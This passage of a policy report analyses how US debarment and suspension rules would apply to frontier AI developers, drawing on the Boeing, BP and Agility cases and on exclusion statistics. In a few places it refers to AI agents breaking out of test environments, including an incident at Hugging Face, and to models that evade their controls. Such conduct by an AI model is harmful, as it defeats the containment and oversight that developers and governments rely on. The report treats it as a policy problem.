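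These imputation provisions fit AI accidents poorly, because they cover conduct by contractors and individuals, and an AI agent is neither. After an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face, an official could not use them to impute the agents' actions to OpenAI. The official would have to find misconduct by the company or its people, such as a manager's decision to let the test continue despite knowing of the danger.

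### Contracts already running

Under the FAR, an agency should decide to end an excluded company's existing contract only after contracting staff, technical staff and lawyers have reviewed the case. Sacilotto describes the aim of an exclusion as freezing the status quo.

Suppose the Department of Energy has a one-year subscription to a developer's model, with options for four more years. If an official at another agency debars the developer in the third month, the department can use the model for nine more months but cannot exercise the next option. It also cannot add work outside the existing contract, which would probably rule out buying access for another laboratory. It could presumably still accept routine updates included in the subscription, so it might receive a newer model from a developer that the other agency had just judged untrustworthy.

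The limits are stricter for orders under GSA's Federal Supply Schedule, the large catalog of pre-negotiated contracts open to all agencies. An agency may place no new orders under an excluded company's Schedule contract, whereas under other indefinite-quantity contracts it may still order up to the guaranteed minimum. If a reseller holds the Schedule contract, the agency is ordering from the reseller, so the rules on subcontractors apply instead.

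### Subcontractors

Federal contractors may not sign a subcontract above $45,000 with an excluded company unless they have a compelling reason. The threshold was $35,000 when Sacilotto wrote in August 2025. Before signing such a subcontract, clause 52.209-6 requires the contractor to notify the contracting officer in writing and explain why the company is excluded, why the contractor needs it anyway, and how the contractor will protect the government. Sacilotto thinks it highly unlikely that any contractor would willingly do this.

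The ban has a large exception for commercially available off-the-shelf items. The FAR defines these as supplies that a company sells in substantial quantities in the commercial marketplace and offers to the government without modification. A defense contractor could buy thousands of ordinary office chairs from an excluded manufacturer without notifying anyone. When the agency is buying commercial products, the notice duty covers only the contractor's direct suppliers, not the companies that supply them.

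When a contract requires the contracting officer's consent before the contractor hires a subcontractor, the officer must refuse an excluded company unless the agency head gives compelling reasons in writing. This rule has no stated threshold or exception for off-the-shelf items.

### Grants and other assistance

Because contract and grant exclusions are reciprocal, even proposing debarment under the FAR immediately blocks new grants and loans. Proposing debarment under the nonprocurement rule does not, so the official's choice of rule can determine whether a developer loses grant eligibility immediately or months later.

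The nonprocurement rule restricts "covered transactions". Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *OMB Guidelines to Agencies on Government-Wide Debarment and Suspension (Nonprocurement)* (2024), these include grants, cooperative agreements, fellowships, loans, loan guarantees, subsidies, insurance and every other nonprocurement transaction that the rule does not exempt. The exemptions include federal employment, most permits issued to protect health, safety or the environment, and personal benefits such as Social Security payments. A debarred developer could therefore still obtain an environmental permit for a new data center.

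A contract that a grant recipient awards under its grant is also a covered transaction if it is worth $25,000 or more, or if a federal official has to consent to it, whatever its size. A university could not spend $30,000 of a federal research grant on a subscription from a debarred developer, although it could pay for the same subscription from tuition income. Unlike the FAR's limits on subcontractors, the rule has no general exception for off-the-shelf items.

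The university might avoid the problem by getting the model from a cloud company. The rule covers the cloud company's payment to the developer, one step further down the chain, only if the agency that awarded the grant has chosen to extend it that far, and the Defense Department has chosen not to.

Existing grants can continue, but agencies may not renew or extend them, except to allow more time at no extra cost. The Code of Federal Regulations bars agency officials from knowingly entering a covered transaction in which an excluded person is a principal, unless the agency grants an exception.

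### Does exclusion bind the Pentagon's prototype agreements?

An exclusion would probably stop a new prototype agreement in practice, but neither the FAR nor the Defense Department's nonprocurement regulation clearly requires this. The gap matters because the Pentagon has used these agreements for important AI work. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* reports that both OpenAI's and Anthropic's "frontier AI" awards were other transaction agreements. The sums may be modest, though, as Poulson found that the Pentagon had obligated $2 million under OpenAI's award, which has a $200 million ceiling.

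The Department of Defense's *Other Transactions Guide* (2023) explains that other transactions are agreements for research, prototypes or production that follows a successful prototype. They are not grants, cooperative agreements or contracts under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), so the FAR's ban on new contracts with excluded companies does not automatically apply to them.

The nonprocurement rule does not clearly fill the gap. It is guidance from the White House budget office, and it binds outsiders only when an agency adopts it by regulation. The Defense Department adopted it in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nonprocurement Debarment and Suspension* (2007), but excluded prototype projects under section 845 of an earlier defense law. The department's guide traces the section 845 authority to 10 U.S.C. 4022, which authorizes today's prototype agreements, so the most natural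 reading is that the regulation still excludes them.

Research agreements are made under a different statute from prototype agreements, 10 U.S.C. 4021, so the regulation probably covers them. Production agreements are harder to classify, because they share a statute with prototype agreements but the regulation leaves out only "prototype projects". The regulation also refers to a separate Defense Department document on section 845 transactions, whose current terms could settle some of these questions.

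The department's guidance makes the gap less important in practice. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, reports that the 2023 guide instructs agreements officers, who sign these deals, to confirm on SAM.gov before an award that the company is not excluded. Most officers would presumably refuse to make an award to an excluded company. But the guide is not a regulation, and it also encourages officials to assume that a practice is allowed if it serves the government's interest and no law, regulation or executive order prohibits it. An officer determined to use an excluded developer's model could try to rely on that advice. The department could remove the doubt by amending its regulation to cover prototype agreements.

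### A debarred developer in the cloud

Suppose the Air Force debars Northlake, an invented AI developer, for three years for lying about safety tests in a bid. Northlake sells its model directly to agencies. A cloud company, which does not control Northlake, also offers the model to its customers, including agencies, and pays Northlake a share of the revenue.

The debarment does not affect the cloud company's own eligibility. Agencies can keep buying its storage and computing, and can keep using Northlake's model under existing contracts and subcontracts. It is harder to say whether the cloud company can include the model in new federal sales.

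The company offering Northlake's model would have two untested arguments. The first is that it has no subcontract with Northlake for any particular federal contract, only a general agreement to offer the model to all its customers. The second is that the model is off the shelf, since agencies get the same version as everyone else. The second argument could fail because the FAR's definition of off-the-shelf items covers supplies, and an official could classify access to a model running on someone else's computers as a service.

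Both arguments fail if Northlake builds a special version for the government. A model adapted for classified networks, or given extra safeguards at an agency's request, is no longer the product that ordinary customers buy. The cloud company could not sign a new subcontract above $45,000 for that version without a compelling reason. The exclusion could block a version with stronger safeguards while leaving the standard one on sale.

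The table shows the likely results if no agency makes an exception.

| Sale | Existing agreement | New business |
|---|---|---|
| Northlake sells directly to an agency under a FAR contract | May continue to the end of the current term | Stops |
| Cloud company sells the standard model to an agency | May continue | Probably continues, if the model counts as off the shelf |
| Cloud company sells a government-only version | May continue | Stops if Northlake's new subcontract exceeds $45,000 |
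| Northlake sells to a university under a federal grant | May continue | Stops at $25,000 or more |
| Northlake makes a prototype agreement with the Pentagon | Probably may continue | Probably stops, but the legal basis is unclear |
| Northlake sells to a private business with no federal contract or grant involved | Continues | Continues |

An agency could stop using Northlake's model through the cloud by turning it off in its own account. To stop such sales across the government, the FAR Council could remove AI models from the off-the-shelf exception and define a developer's general agreement with a cloud company as a subcontract. Agencies could also write contract terms that prohibit models from excluded developers, whoever supplies them. A supply chain risk order could reach further than debarment because it can exclude a product as well as a company.

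### What exclusion leaves alone

A debarred developer can still sell to consumers, private businesses and foreign governments. States can generally buy from it with their own money under their own rules, but federal limits apply when they spend federal grants.

Debarment also does not stop the developer from training a more capable model or releasing it to the public, because the debarring official has no power to order a pause. If the problem is a test environment that lets AI agents escape, the developer can keep running the same tests after the government stops buying from it.

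The official may be able to influence training indirectly through an administrative agreement. Sacilotto notes that the FAR does not set the terms of these agreements, so an official could offer to let the developer stay eligible if it allows an outside monitor to inspect its test environments. A developer that did not need the federal business could refuse.

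## Can the government exclude a developer it depends on?

The government can exclude a supplier it depends on, but it usually keeps buying whatever it can't get elsewhere. In the best-known cases, agencies excluded large suppliers, or parts of them, for more than a year, although critics call the largest contractors "too big to debar". The agencies made exceptions for the purchases they needed most and ended the exclusions with settlements. How many exceptions an AI developer would get depends largely on how easily agencies could replace its models.

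### The compelling-reason exception

An excluded company can win new federal work if the head of the buying agency determines in writing that there is a compelling reason. Neither the codified FAR nor the text in *FAR Overhaul* defines "compelling reason." The Pentagon's supplement, in *209.405 Effect of listing*, gives examples: only the excluded contractor can provide the goods, the need is urgent, or the contractor already has an agreement with an agency about the misconduct that led to the exclusion.

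The buying agency makes the exception, and it doesn't need the consent of the agency that excluded the company. This protects the military if another agency misjudges what the military can do without. But it also lets the agency that most wants the product decide whether the exclusion will apply.

Federal law requires the military to notify GSA of each exception so that GSA can publish the notice. Civilian agencies have no such duty, according to GSA's *Compelling Reasons Determinations* page. If the Department of Energy made an exception for an excluded AI developer, the public might never learn of it. Even the military's record is incomplete. According to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), the Government Accountability Office counted 14 Pentagon exceptions in fiscal years 2009 through 2011 and found that the department had not been sending GSA the notices.

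### Boeing's rockets, 2003 to 2005

In 1998 Boeing and Lockheed Martin competed to launch military satellites on a new generation of rockets. An Air Force inquiry later found that Boeing had held thousands of pages of Lockheed's confidential documents during the competition, according to Jablonski's *Air Force lifts Boeing suspension*. On July 24, 2003, the Air Force suspended the three Boeing units responsible for the rockets. The rest of Boeing, including its military aircraft business, stayed eligible.

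The Air Force also went further than a suspension allows. It moved seven launches from Boeing to Lockheed, disqualified Boeing from three more and gave Lockheed those too. Lockheed got permission to develop a launch site at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California.

The Air Force began making exceptions within weeks. It waived the suspension in August, and on September 30 it ordered a Boeing launch from Vandenberg for the National Reconnaissance Office. It called the order a "compelling need exception" because only Boeing could then fly the mission, according to *AIR FORCE AWARDS FINAL EELV BUY II* (U.S. Marine Corps Forces, Pacific, 2003). *Boeing snares Air Force deal despite ongoing suspension* (The Seattle Times, 2003) reported that Lockheed's $220 million California pad would not be ready for the 2005 launch.

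In December the Air Force bought another reconnaissance launch, this one to lift off from Florida, where Lockheed could fly. It gave Lockheed the order without competition because Boeing was ineligible, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Officials announce EELV contract award* (2003). Excluding Boeing had made the Air Force more dependent on Lockheed, its only other supplier.

Officials had expected Boeing's suspension to last two or three months. It lasted 20 months, the longest for a major defense contractor, according to the Air Force. It ended in March 2005 with an interim agreement, under which a retired Air Force general would check Boeing's reforms and report to the Air Force. Boeing also reimbursed the Air Force $1.9 million for reviewing the matter. The Air Force could reinstate the suspension if prosecutors indicted Boeing or new evidence emerged.

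Peter Teets, the acting Air Force secretary, said Boeing had taken significant action to put its past conduct right. He also called it "imperative that we have two proven launch systems", according to FlightGlobal's *Manufacturer free to bid for launch contracts after 20-month ban is lifted*. The Air Force then resumed planning a competition for another 18 to 24 launches. Boeing's reforms and the Air Force's needs both favored ending the suspension, so the outcome is weak evidence that the reforms alone would have been enough.

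### BP after Deepwater Horizon, 2012 to 2014

The BP case is closer to a safety sanction. On April 20, 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, destroying the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killing 11 workers. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspended BP on November 28, 2012, about two weeks after BP agreed to plead guilty to crimes including manslaughter and obstruction of Congress. The agency eventually suspended 25 BP entities, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *EPA lifts post-Macondo contract suspension in agreement with BP* (2014).

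EPA had used narrower measures against BP before. EPA's *Administrative Agreement* (2014) lists convictions over a 2005 explosion at a Texas refinery and 2006 oil spills in Alaska. After each conviction, EPA disqualified the facility where the crime had occurred. Jeanne Pascal, an EPA attorney who had reviewed BP's possible debarment, later said that the military's interest in keeping BP was an insurmountable obstacle to broader sanctions, according to the Center for Public Integrity. In fiscal 2011, BP sold about $1.4 billion of fuel to the Defense Logistics Agency, the Pentagon's main fuel buyer, which was about a tenth of the fuel the agency bought that year.

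The agency made its first exception nine days after the suspension, allowing fuel purchases at airports where Air BP, the company's aviation business, was the only supplier. In August 2013 the agency considered a three-year contract with Air BP at an airport in Romania that the US military used. Air BP was the only supplier there, but the earlier exception already allowed the military to buy fuel from it without a contract.

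The Defense Logistics Agency's *Compelling Reasons Determination Request* relied partly on cost. Buying fuel without the contract, which was worth about $17.4 million, would add 25 cents a gallon, or about $1.2 million over three years. It also would not guarantee enough military-grade fuel if airport traffic suddenly increased. The agency's headquarters approved the exception. An agency can evidently find a compelling reason even when it has a workable but more expensive alternative.

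BP also had a lot to lose, since the exclusion kept it from getting new federal drilling leases in the Gulf. EPA reaffirmed the suspension in July 2013, BP sued the next month, and EPA proposed debarment in November. They settled on March 13, 2014, after BP had been excluded for more than 15 months. The agreement ran for five years and required an independent auditor to report on BP's compliance. BP's parent company guaranteed that the other BP companies would meet their obligations.

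The agreement also required BP's exploration company to comply with its criminal probation, which covered the safety of deepwater drilling. The agreement is a useful precedent for AI because it shows that a debarring official can make a company's eligibility depend on technical safety work and outside checks.

### Agility in Iraq and Afghanistan

In November 2009 the Defense Logistics Agency suspended Agility, a Kuwaiti company that supplied food to American troops, after prosecutors charged it with defrauding the government. Between December 2009 and May 2010, the Army made seven exceptions to extend work by Agility and its affiliates. Five covered freight deliveries under subcontracts with KBR, a large military contractor. The Army's debarring official wrote that a disruption could endanger personnel and that the Army could not find a replacement in time.

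The other two exceptions extended the construction of a warehouse in Iraq by two months and the operation of a dining facility by eight months. POGO reported that the Defense Logistics Agency also made at least two exceptions for one of the contracts involved in the alleged fraud, even though it had itself suspended Agility.

The exclusion continued despite the exceptions. Agility's affiliates were still fighting their suspension in court in 2013, and the company didn't settle the fraud case until 2017. Agility was essential to the Army at first, but the Army could use the exceptions to find other suppliers.

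### Do large contractors escape, or do they reform?

Critics can point to companies that agencies never excluded. In *FCPA Sanctions*, a 2011 law review article, Stevenson and Wagoner examine BAE Systems, a British arms manufacturer. BAE paid about $400 million in March 2010 over corrupt practices abroad, then won more than $6 billion in federal contracts over the following year. Stevenson and Wagoner argue that the government should buy from a wider range of companies so that it can credibly threaten to exclude any one of them.

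Defenders of the system argue that the small number of exclusions may understate its successes, because a company that repairs its controls under threat of exclusion no longer needs to be excluded. *Contractor Suspension and Debarment* (2012), by Arnold & Porter, a law firm that defends contractors, therefore rejects the idea that more exclusions mean better protection for the government.

Yukins and Drabkin (2024) warn against automatic exclusion in *Assessing Contractor Labor Law Violations Responsibility and Debarment*. They describe a Pentagon-sponsored study that found repeated or willful wage-law violations at four of the 10 largest defense contractors. Automatically debarring these companies could seriously disrupt military supply. Automatic debarment could also make companies less willing to settle violations, since a settlement might count against them later.

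Large companies do not always escape sanctions. Boeing lost 10 launches and had to stay out of rocket competitions for 20 months. But BP's history suggests that the threat of sanctions does not always make companies reform. Two BP companies were still on probation for earlier crimes when the Gulf well blew out, and EPA had already disqualified the Alaska and Texas facilities. Those measures did not apply to the part of BP responsible for the well. A company-wide exclusion in 2009 might not have prevented the disaster either, but it would have given BP's senior management a stronger reason to examine safety across the group.

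The exceptions made for Boeing and BP exposed the government to little of the risk behind the exclusions. Boeing's offense was holding a competitor's documents during a bidding contest, and the September 2003 launch order involved no competition. BP's offense concerned offshore drilling, and its exception was for refueling aircraft in Romania. An exception for an AI developer often could not avoid the original risk. If an official excluded a developer because its models evade their controls, an agency that made an exception would probably be buying one of those models.

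### How replaceable is a frontier AI developer?

For ordinary office work, an agency could probably replace any single developer. In 2025, the Pentagon alone made awards to four frontier developers. Even three or four suitable suppliers would give the government more alternatives than it had with two rocket companies or one fuel supplier at a Romanian airport.

Labrynth, which makes software for permits and regulatory compliance, had to move the products it sells from Anthropic's Claude to Google's Gemini in early 2026, after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, Washington Technology reported. It kept Claude for its own programming, and its head of product called the possibility of losing it there "a big concern". An industry source said that other contractors used Anthropic's models to review code or test the security of products they sold to the government.

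These accounts suggest that agencies could replace a model more easily in a finished product than in specialized technical work, but they are too few to show how long a large agency would need. The agency would have to retest every system it had built around the old model, and might need new security approvals before using a replacement on classified networks. It would not have to wait for new facilities, though, as it might if it switched to a launch company that still had to build a launch pad.

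The Pentagon may depend more on particular capabilities than on a particular company. In October 2026, 17 former national security officials asked a federal appeals court to reconsider its decision upholding the Pentagon's action against Anthropic. According to MeriTalk, their brief cited the Pentagon's continued interest in Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity abilities, as an example of the harm the exclusion could do. The officials were arguing one side of the case, so their example is not an independent finding.

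Even if they are right, wanting a better model is different from being unable to work without it. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic despite any interest it had in Mythos, which is good evidence that an agency can exclude a leading developer when its own leaders want to. It is weaker evidence about a safety case, in which a debarring official at another agency might start the proceedings and the Pentagon, as a customer, might ask for an exception.

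The government would have a harder problem if several developers had similar lapses, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. Excluding both would leave agencies more dependent on the remaining developers, whose containment might be no better. An automatic debarment rule for such incidents could remove much of the market at once, as Yukins and Drabkin feared for defense contractors.

Agencies can reduce this dependence before any incident by keeping a second developer's model tested and approved for important tasks. This would take money and staff time, and the second model might be worse. But an agency that had never tested an alternative could easily argue that it needed an exception.

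### Which narrower sanctions would be credible?

*Subpart 9.4* allows officials to limit a debarment to particular divisions, organizational elements or commodities instead of excluding the whole company. In February 2012, for example, the Air Force proposed to debar only the San Antonio office of Booz Allen Hamilton, a large consulting firm, after a new employee brought it inside information from his previous job at the Air Force. The Air Force lifted the exclusion that April. Officials can also exclude an individual executive and leave the company eligible.

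**Excluding one product line.** Excluding a single product line would be most credible against a diversified company such as Google or Microsoft, because agencies could keep their email and cloud storage. It would be harder with a developer whose chatbot and coding assistant run on the same model. The official could instead try to exclude a type of product, such as software agents that act on outside networks without human approval, but it is unclear whether the FAR's word "commodities" would cover such a category.

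The official would also need to identify which of the developer's controls had failed. If every model passes through the same insecure test environment, excluding one product would leave the cause in place. EPA's earlier measures against BP had a similar weakness. They applied to individual facilities, and the next disaster came from another part of the company.

**Pausing new awards.** A suspension already pauses new awards while allowing existing contracts to continue. Suppose a Navy official suspends Northlake, the invented developer from the previous section, after its managers lie about a safety test. Navy analysts who use its model to summarize reports can move to another supplier when their contract ends. A cyber defense team says no other model finds software flaws as well and asks for an exception.

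The Navy could grant a six-month exception for that team alone and require the team to test alternatives during that time. It could also keep the model off networks where a failure would be most dangerous. Northlake would lose most of its new Navy business, but the Navy would keep the one use it could not yet replace. The threat of exclusion would be less credible if the Navy let every office request an exception with no end date, because Northlake could expect to keep most of its sales.

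**An administrative agreement with an outside monitor** is probably the most realistic result for a developer that agencies depend on heavily, because the agencies could keep using its models while it repaired its controls. The monitor could inspect the developer's test environments, confirm that containment works before the next dangerous test, and report directly to the debarring official. As in the Boeing agreement, the official could reserve the right to reinstate the suspension if new evidence emerged.

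The monitor would need technical expertise and access to the developer's internal records, and the developer would have to stop the relevant tests if the monitor found a serious weakness. A developer might resist these terms if it believed agencies could not do without its models. BP first accepted outside monitors in a criminal plea agreement, and Boeing agreed to a compliance officer after its rocket units had been suspended for 20 months. A developer that faced neither prosecution nor a costly exclusion might not agree to a strict monitor until an agency had shown that it could buy from another supplier.

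## How often are firms excluded, and does exclusion deter misconduct?

In fiscal 2023, the largest federal agencies excluded between about 1,200 and 2,600 people and businesses, and other counts suggest that few of them were large companies. There is little research on whether the threat of exclusion deters misconduct, and the most direct evidence comes from an economic model and a laboratory experiment rather than from American contractors. For a large AI developer, the expected cost of exclusion after a safety lapse is probably small compared with its revenue.

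### The official count

The Interagency Suspension and Debarment Committee (ISDC), where agencies decide which of them will lead a case, reports the official figures to Congress. The figures cover exclusions by 24 large departments and agencies under both the FAR and the nonprocurement rule. The law firm Bradley summarized the earlier reports in its *Suspension & Debarment Annual Report* (2019), its *Suspension and Debarment Annual Report* (2021) and a third article, Bradley (2022). The 2023 figures are from ISDC's *Section 873 Report to Congress*.

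| Fiscal year | Suspensions | Proposed debarments | Debarments | Total actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 480 | 1,542 | 1,334 | 3,356 |
| 2019 | 722 | 1,437 | 1,199 | 3,358 |
| 2020 | 415 | 1,317 | 1,256 | 2,988 |
| 2023 | 423 | 1,165 | 1,009 | 2,597 |

Activity was already falling before the pandemic, from 3,640 actions in 2017 (Inside Government Contracts, *Five Takeaways from the Annual Report*, 2019). The total was 3 percent higher in 2023 than in 2022.

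ISDC counts each step in excluding a contractor as a separate action. If the Army suspends a contractor in November, proposes to debar it in March and debars it in June, ISDC counts three actions. The number of people and businesses affected in 2023 was therefore at most 2,597. It was probably at least 1,165, the number of proposed debarments, since few would have received two proposals in one year. ISDC also counts a company and each of its excluded managers separately, and it doesn't report how many of the total were companies.

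The Department of Homeland Security took 681 of the actions in 2023, about a quarter. The Defense Department and its military branches took 590. GSA, which negotiates the OneGov deals, proposed 30 debarments, imposed 16 and suspended nobody.

Debarring officials received 2,018 referrals in 2023 and declined only 56, although they may have put others on hold to wait for more evidence. If serious misconduct goes unaddressed, a likely reason is that nobody referred it. AI safety lapses could easily go unreferred too, because auditors who check invoices would not normally see a developer's test results.

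### Robbins and Nguyen's count

Robbins and Nguyen, both former debarring officials, counted 258 exclusions in fiscal 2025, down from 415 the year before and the lowest in their 10-year series (*Suspension And Debarment: FY 2025 By The Numbers*, 2025). They use SAM.gov data, partly because the ISDC reports come out late. The report for 2023 is dated December 31, 2024, and was still the latest when they wrote in November 2025.

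Robbins and Nguyen's totals are much lower than ISDC's because they count each excluded person or business once, however many notices it received, and cover only a selection of agencies that matter to contractors. They leave out Homeland Security, whose data they call "especially noisy", but they looked at it separately and found a slight increase in its exclusions since 2023. The fall from 415 to 258 is therefore good evidence of a decline at the agencies they selected, but not across the whole government.

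The two series can move in opposite directions. ISDC's total rose slightly in 2023, while Robbins reported that his had fallen dramatically. The gap may also exist because SAM.gov's ordinary exclusion files list only exclusions active on a given date. A count based on those files would miss a company that an agency proposed to debar in January and cleared in March, even if the company had lost contracts in between.

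Robbins published an edition for fiscal 2026 on November 20, 2026, but Law360 offers Robbins (2026) only to subscribers.

Lawyers disagree about why exclusions have declined. Ouellette (2026) argues in *Avoiding Suspension and Debarment* that agencies now resolve more cases by other means. Her example is Teledyne RISI, which remains an active contractor after paying $1.5 million to settle allegations that it supplied ejection-seat components containing unapproved microelectronics.

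ISDC's figures count against this explanation, at least for 2023. Agencies signed 47 administrative agreements that year, more than 70 percent fewer than in 2021, and sent 97 pre-notice letters, about 40 percent fewer than in 2022. Both numbers should have risen if agencies had been replacing exclusion with milder measures. The figures don't include settlements with the Justice Department, like Teledyne's, which might account for some of the difference.

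Robbins suggested other reasons in his 2024 edition. Contractors may have become more honest, investigators may be referring fewer good cases, or agencies may lack staff. Officials may also have come to see excluding individuals as punitive. He had no data to choose between these explanations.

### The Small Business Administration's mass suspensions

SBA suspended so many borrowers in 2026 that its announcements could give a misleading picture of how often contractors face exclusion. SBA (2026) announced in February that it had suspended 111,620 borrowers in California. It added 27,486 in Ohio in June and 7,800 in Wisconsin in July. With the roughly 6,900 it had already suspended in Minnesota, the total is more than 153,000, or over 360 times the number of suspensions in ISDC's 2023 report.

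SBA suspected these borrowers of fraud on pandemic relief loans and presumably suspended them all under the nonprocurement rule, as it had in Minnesota. A suspended borrower also becomes ineligible for federal contracts, but most of these borrowers had probably never sought one. If ISDC includes them in its fiscal 2026 report, that year's total will be nearly useless as a measure of how agencies treat contractors.

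In January 2026, SBA also suspended more than 1,000 companies from its 8(a) program, which helps small disadvantaged businesses win federal contracts. The companies made up about a quarter of the program, according to McAdams and colleagues, and had missed a deadline to submit three years of financial documents. SBA suspended them under the program's own regulations. Ward & Berry's *What 8(a) Firms Need to Know About the SBA’s Recent Suspension Notices* distinguishes these suspensions from SBA's move in February to remove more than 150 Washington companies it considered too wealthy for the program. Neither action was a finding under the FAR that a company could not be trusted with a contract.

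### Who gets excluded?

More than half of the 258 exclusions in fiscal 2025 were of individuals. Ouellette reports 135 individuals, 78 firms and 45 "special entities", Robbins's term for companies that don't appear to be government contractors. Individuals also account for most of the decline since fiscal 2016, when the same series had 1,738 individuals and 284 firms.

The agencies in the series excluded far more small American firms than large ones in every year except fiscal 2020, for which Robbins gave no figures by size. The authors generally treat a firm as small if it has fewer than 100 employees or annual revenue below $10 million, and they admit that this involves judgment. The pattern does not prove that officials favor large companies, because small contractors greatly outnumber large ones. Testing for favoritism would require comparing small and large firms that had committed similar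 misconduct.

POGO's *Federal Contractor Misconduct* (2002) comes closer to such a test, though it covers only 43 large contractors. POGO found that 16 of them had criminal convictions since 1990, for 28 violations in all. Agencies had suspended or debarred only one of the 43, a unit of General Electric. This is strong evidence that agencies seldom excluded large contractors after a conviction in the 1990s. But it is old, comes from a group that campaigns for tougher enforcement, and predates the suspensions of Boeing and BP.

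Large companies seem to escape exclusion in other countries too. *An Economic Analysis of Debarment* (Auriol and Søreide, 2017) cites an OECD report which found that only two of 427 foreign bribery cases led to debarment.

### Does the threat deter misconduct?

Few exclusions could mean that the threat of exclusion keeps companies from misbehaving, or that it is too weak for them to take seriously. Researchers have therefore tried other ways to find out whether exclusion deters misconduct.

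Auriol and Søreide built a mathematical model of bribery in public purchasing. In the model, several firms can supply the same product, and an official decides whether to hold an open competition or buy directly from one firm. A firm can bribe the official to skip the competition. If the government detects the bribe, it debars the firm, which loses its profits from future competitions.

Those profits depend heavily on the number of competitors. For a purchase of size Q, a firm that faces no competition expects a profit of Q/2, while each of N competing firms expects Q/(N(N+1)). With two firms, each expects Q/6 from honest competition and an extra Q/3 if it can avoid competing through bribery. The gain from bribery therefore equals the expected profit from two future competitions. With four firms, it equals the profit from nine, and with 10 firms, from 54. This calculation omits the cost of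 the bribe and the chance of escaping detection, but it shows why losing future business is a weak deterrent when many firms compete.

Auriol and Søreide conclude that debarment makes little difference where competition is strong. Where there are few suppliers, it may deter bribery if those suppliers value future government contracts and run some risk of being caught. But removing one of a few suppliers also makes it easier for the rest to fix prices. The summary of the published version, *An Economic Analysis of Debarment*, adds that debarment can be effective against a price-fixing group only if the government targets one member at a time.

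Debarment may deter frontier AI developers less than this reasoning suggests, even though there are few of them. In the model, a firm breaks the rules to win a government contract, so both its gain and its possible loss depend on government business. A developer that skips a safety test mainly gains an earlier release to all its customers, and that gain can be many times larger than anything it would lose in federal sales.

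Cerrone, Hermstruewer and Robalo (2021), in *Debarment and collusion in procurement auctions*, report what they describe as the first laboratory experiment on debarment. Participants bid in auctions where they could collude to raise prices. The threat of debarment reduced collusion compared with a market without sanctions, and longer debarments deterred more. Shorter debarments made the auctions less efficient and led the remaining bidders to charge more. This is causal evidence that people respond to the threat, but firms, unlike the participants, can fall back on other customers and have lawyers negotiate a settlement.

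Studies of real companies mostly show how exclusion harms them. *The employee costs of corporate debarment in public procurement* (Szerman, 2023) uses a Brazilian policy change that imposed stricter penalties on corrupt firms. Debarred firms employed considerably fewer people afterward and were more likely to leave the formal economy, and their workers' annual earnings fell. The losses came from government contracts. Exclusion can therefore hurt a company that depends on the government, as well as employees who may have done nothing wrong. The study did not measure whether the penalties deterred misconduct at other companies.

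*Defense procurement fraud, penalties, and contractor influence* (Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk, 1999) examined share prices after press reports of investigations, indictments and suspensions for military procurement fraud. The affected companies' shares performed significantly worse than expected. The losses were smaller for the 100 largest defense contractors, even after the study accounted for company size. Investors may have expected the military to treat its most important suppliers more gently. If executives shared that expectation, the threat of penalties would have deterred them less.

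Evidence on repeat offending is also discouraging, although it concerns fines rather than exclusion. *Fraud in the DoD* (McLaughlin and Rowe, 2019), a master's thesis by two members of the Air Force, examined 511 fraud cases involving 96 defense contractors between 1995 and 2018. The contractors had paid $13.5 billion in penalties. The thesis found little or no statistical relationship between fines and fraud up to five years later. One possible reason is that the penalties were small relative to the contractors' business. The 10 largest contractors' penalties over the whole period came to less than 5 percent of their Pentagon awards in fiscal 2018 alone.

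The thesis can't show that fines had no effect, because it included only discovered fraud and because companies that commit more fraud may also receive larger fines. It also did not test whether exclusion would have worked better. According to POGO's *Fraud Convictions and Settlements Won't Staunch Flow of Pentagon Contract Dollars*, the Pentagon first told Congress that its remedies for contractor wrongdoing were sufficient, but later reported that it was "not clear" whether they could deter and punish fraud.

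None of these studies measures whether the threat of US debarment makes contractors behave better. Auriol and Søreide looked for evidence behind a United Nations claim that debarment had "proven to be an effective tool" against corruption and found none. Szerman writes in a working paper that empirical evidence on debarment's consequences is scarce. A convincing US study might compare contractors' conduct before and after their main agency began excluding firms more often, using random audits to find misconduct that the firms had not reported.

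### What would a large developer expect to lose?

A simple calculation shows how much the low probability of exclusion matters. It concerns an invented developer that has had a serious safety lapse.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Federal sales | $400 million a year | Invented |
| Length of exclusion | 18 months | Between BP's 15 months and Boeing's 20 |
| Share of federal sales lost | Half | Invented; existing contracts usually continue |
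| Profit on the lost sales | 50 percent | Invented |
| Chance of exclusion | 1 in 16 | POGO's count, if the suspended firm was among the 16 with convictions |

Over 18 months the developer would normally sell $600 million to the government. Exclusion would cost it half of those sales, or $300 million, and therefore $150 million in profit. With a 1 in 16 chance of exclusion, the expected loss is about $9.4 million. The developer would gain financially by skipping a test if getting the model to market sooner brought in more than that. At the rate in the OECD's bribery cases, two in 427, the expected loss would be only about $700,000.

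Even the higher figure is less than 0.25 percent of revenue for a developer earning $4 billion a year. It may also be too high, because POGO's rate is for companies with criminal convictions, and a safety lapse may not break any law.

The calculation leaves out other consequences of exclusion, any of which could influence a company more than the lost contracts would. Private customers might leave a developer that the government had declared untrustworthy, and a diversified company could lose federal sales of other products. Executives might also fear for their own careers, since officials exclude individuals more often than firms.

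Longer exclusions would not change the result much. Doubling the exclusion from 18 months to the usual three-year limit would raise the expected loss to about $19 million, or somewhat more as existing contracts expired. Keeping it at 18 months but raising the chance of exclusion from 1 in 16 to 1 in 2 would raise the expected loss to $75 million.

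## Why did the 2000 contractor "blacklisting" rule last only a year?

The rule ended quickly because an outgoing administration had made it by regulation, without a new statute, and the next administration could undo it the same way. It was also seriously flawed because it required contracting officers to judge whether companies complied with tax, labor, environmental, antitrust and consumer law, but gave them nobody to consult except their agency's own lawyers. The FAR Council published the rule on December 20, 2000, and revoked it on December 27, 2001. It was in force for 74 days of that period.

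Supporters called it the contractor responsibility rule. Opponents called it the "blacklisting" rule, because they expected officers to use it to shut companies out.

### Why the Clinton administration wanted it

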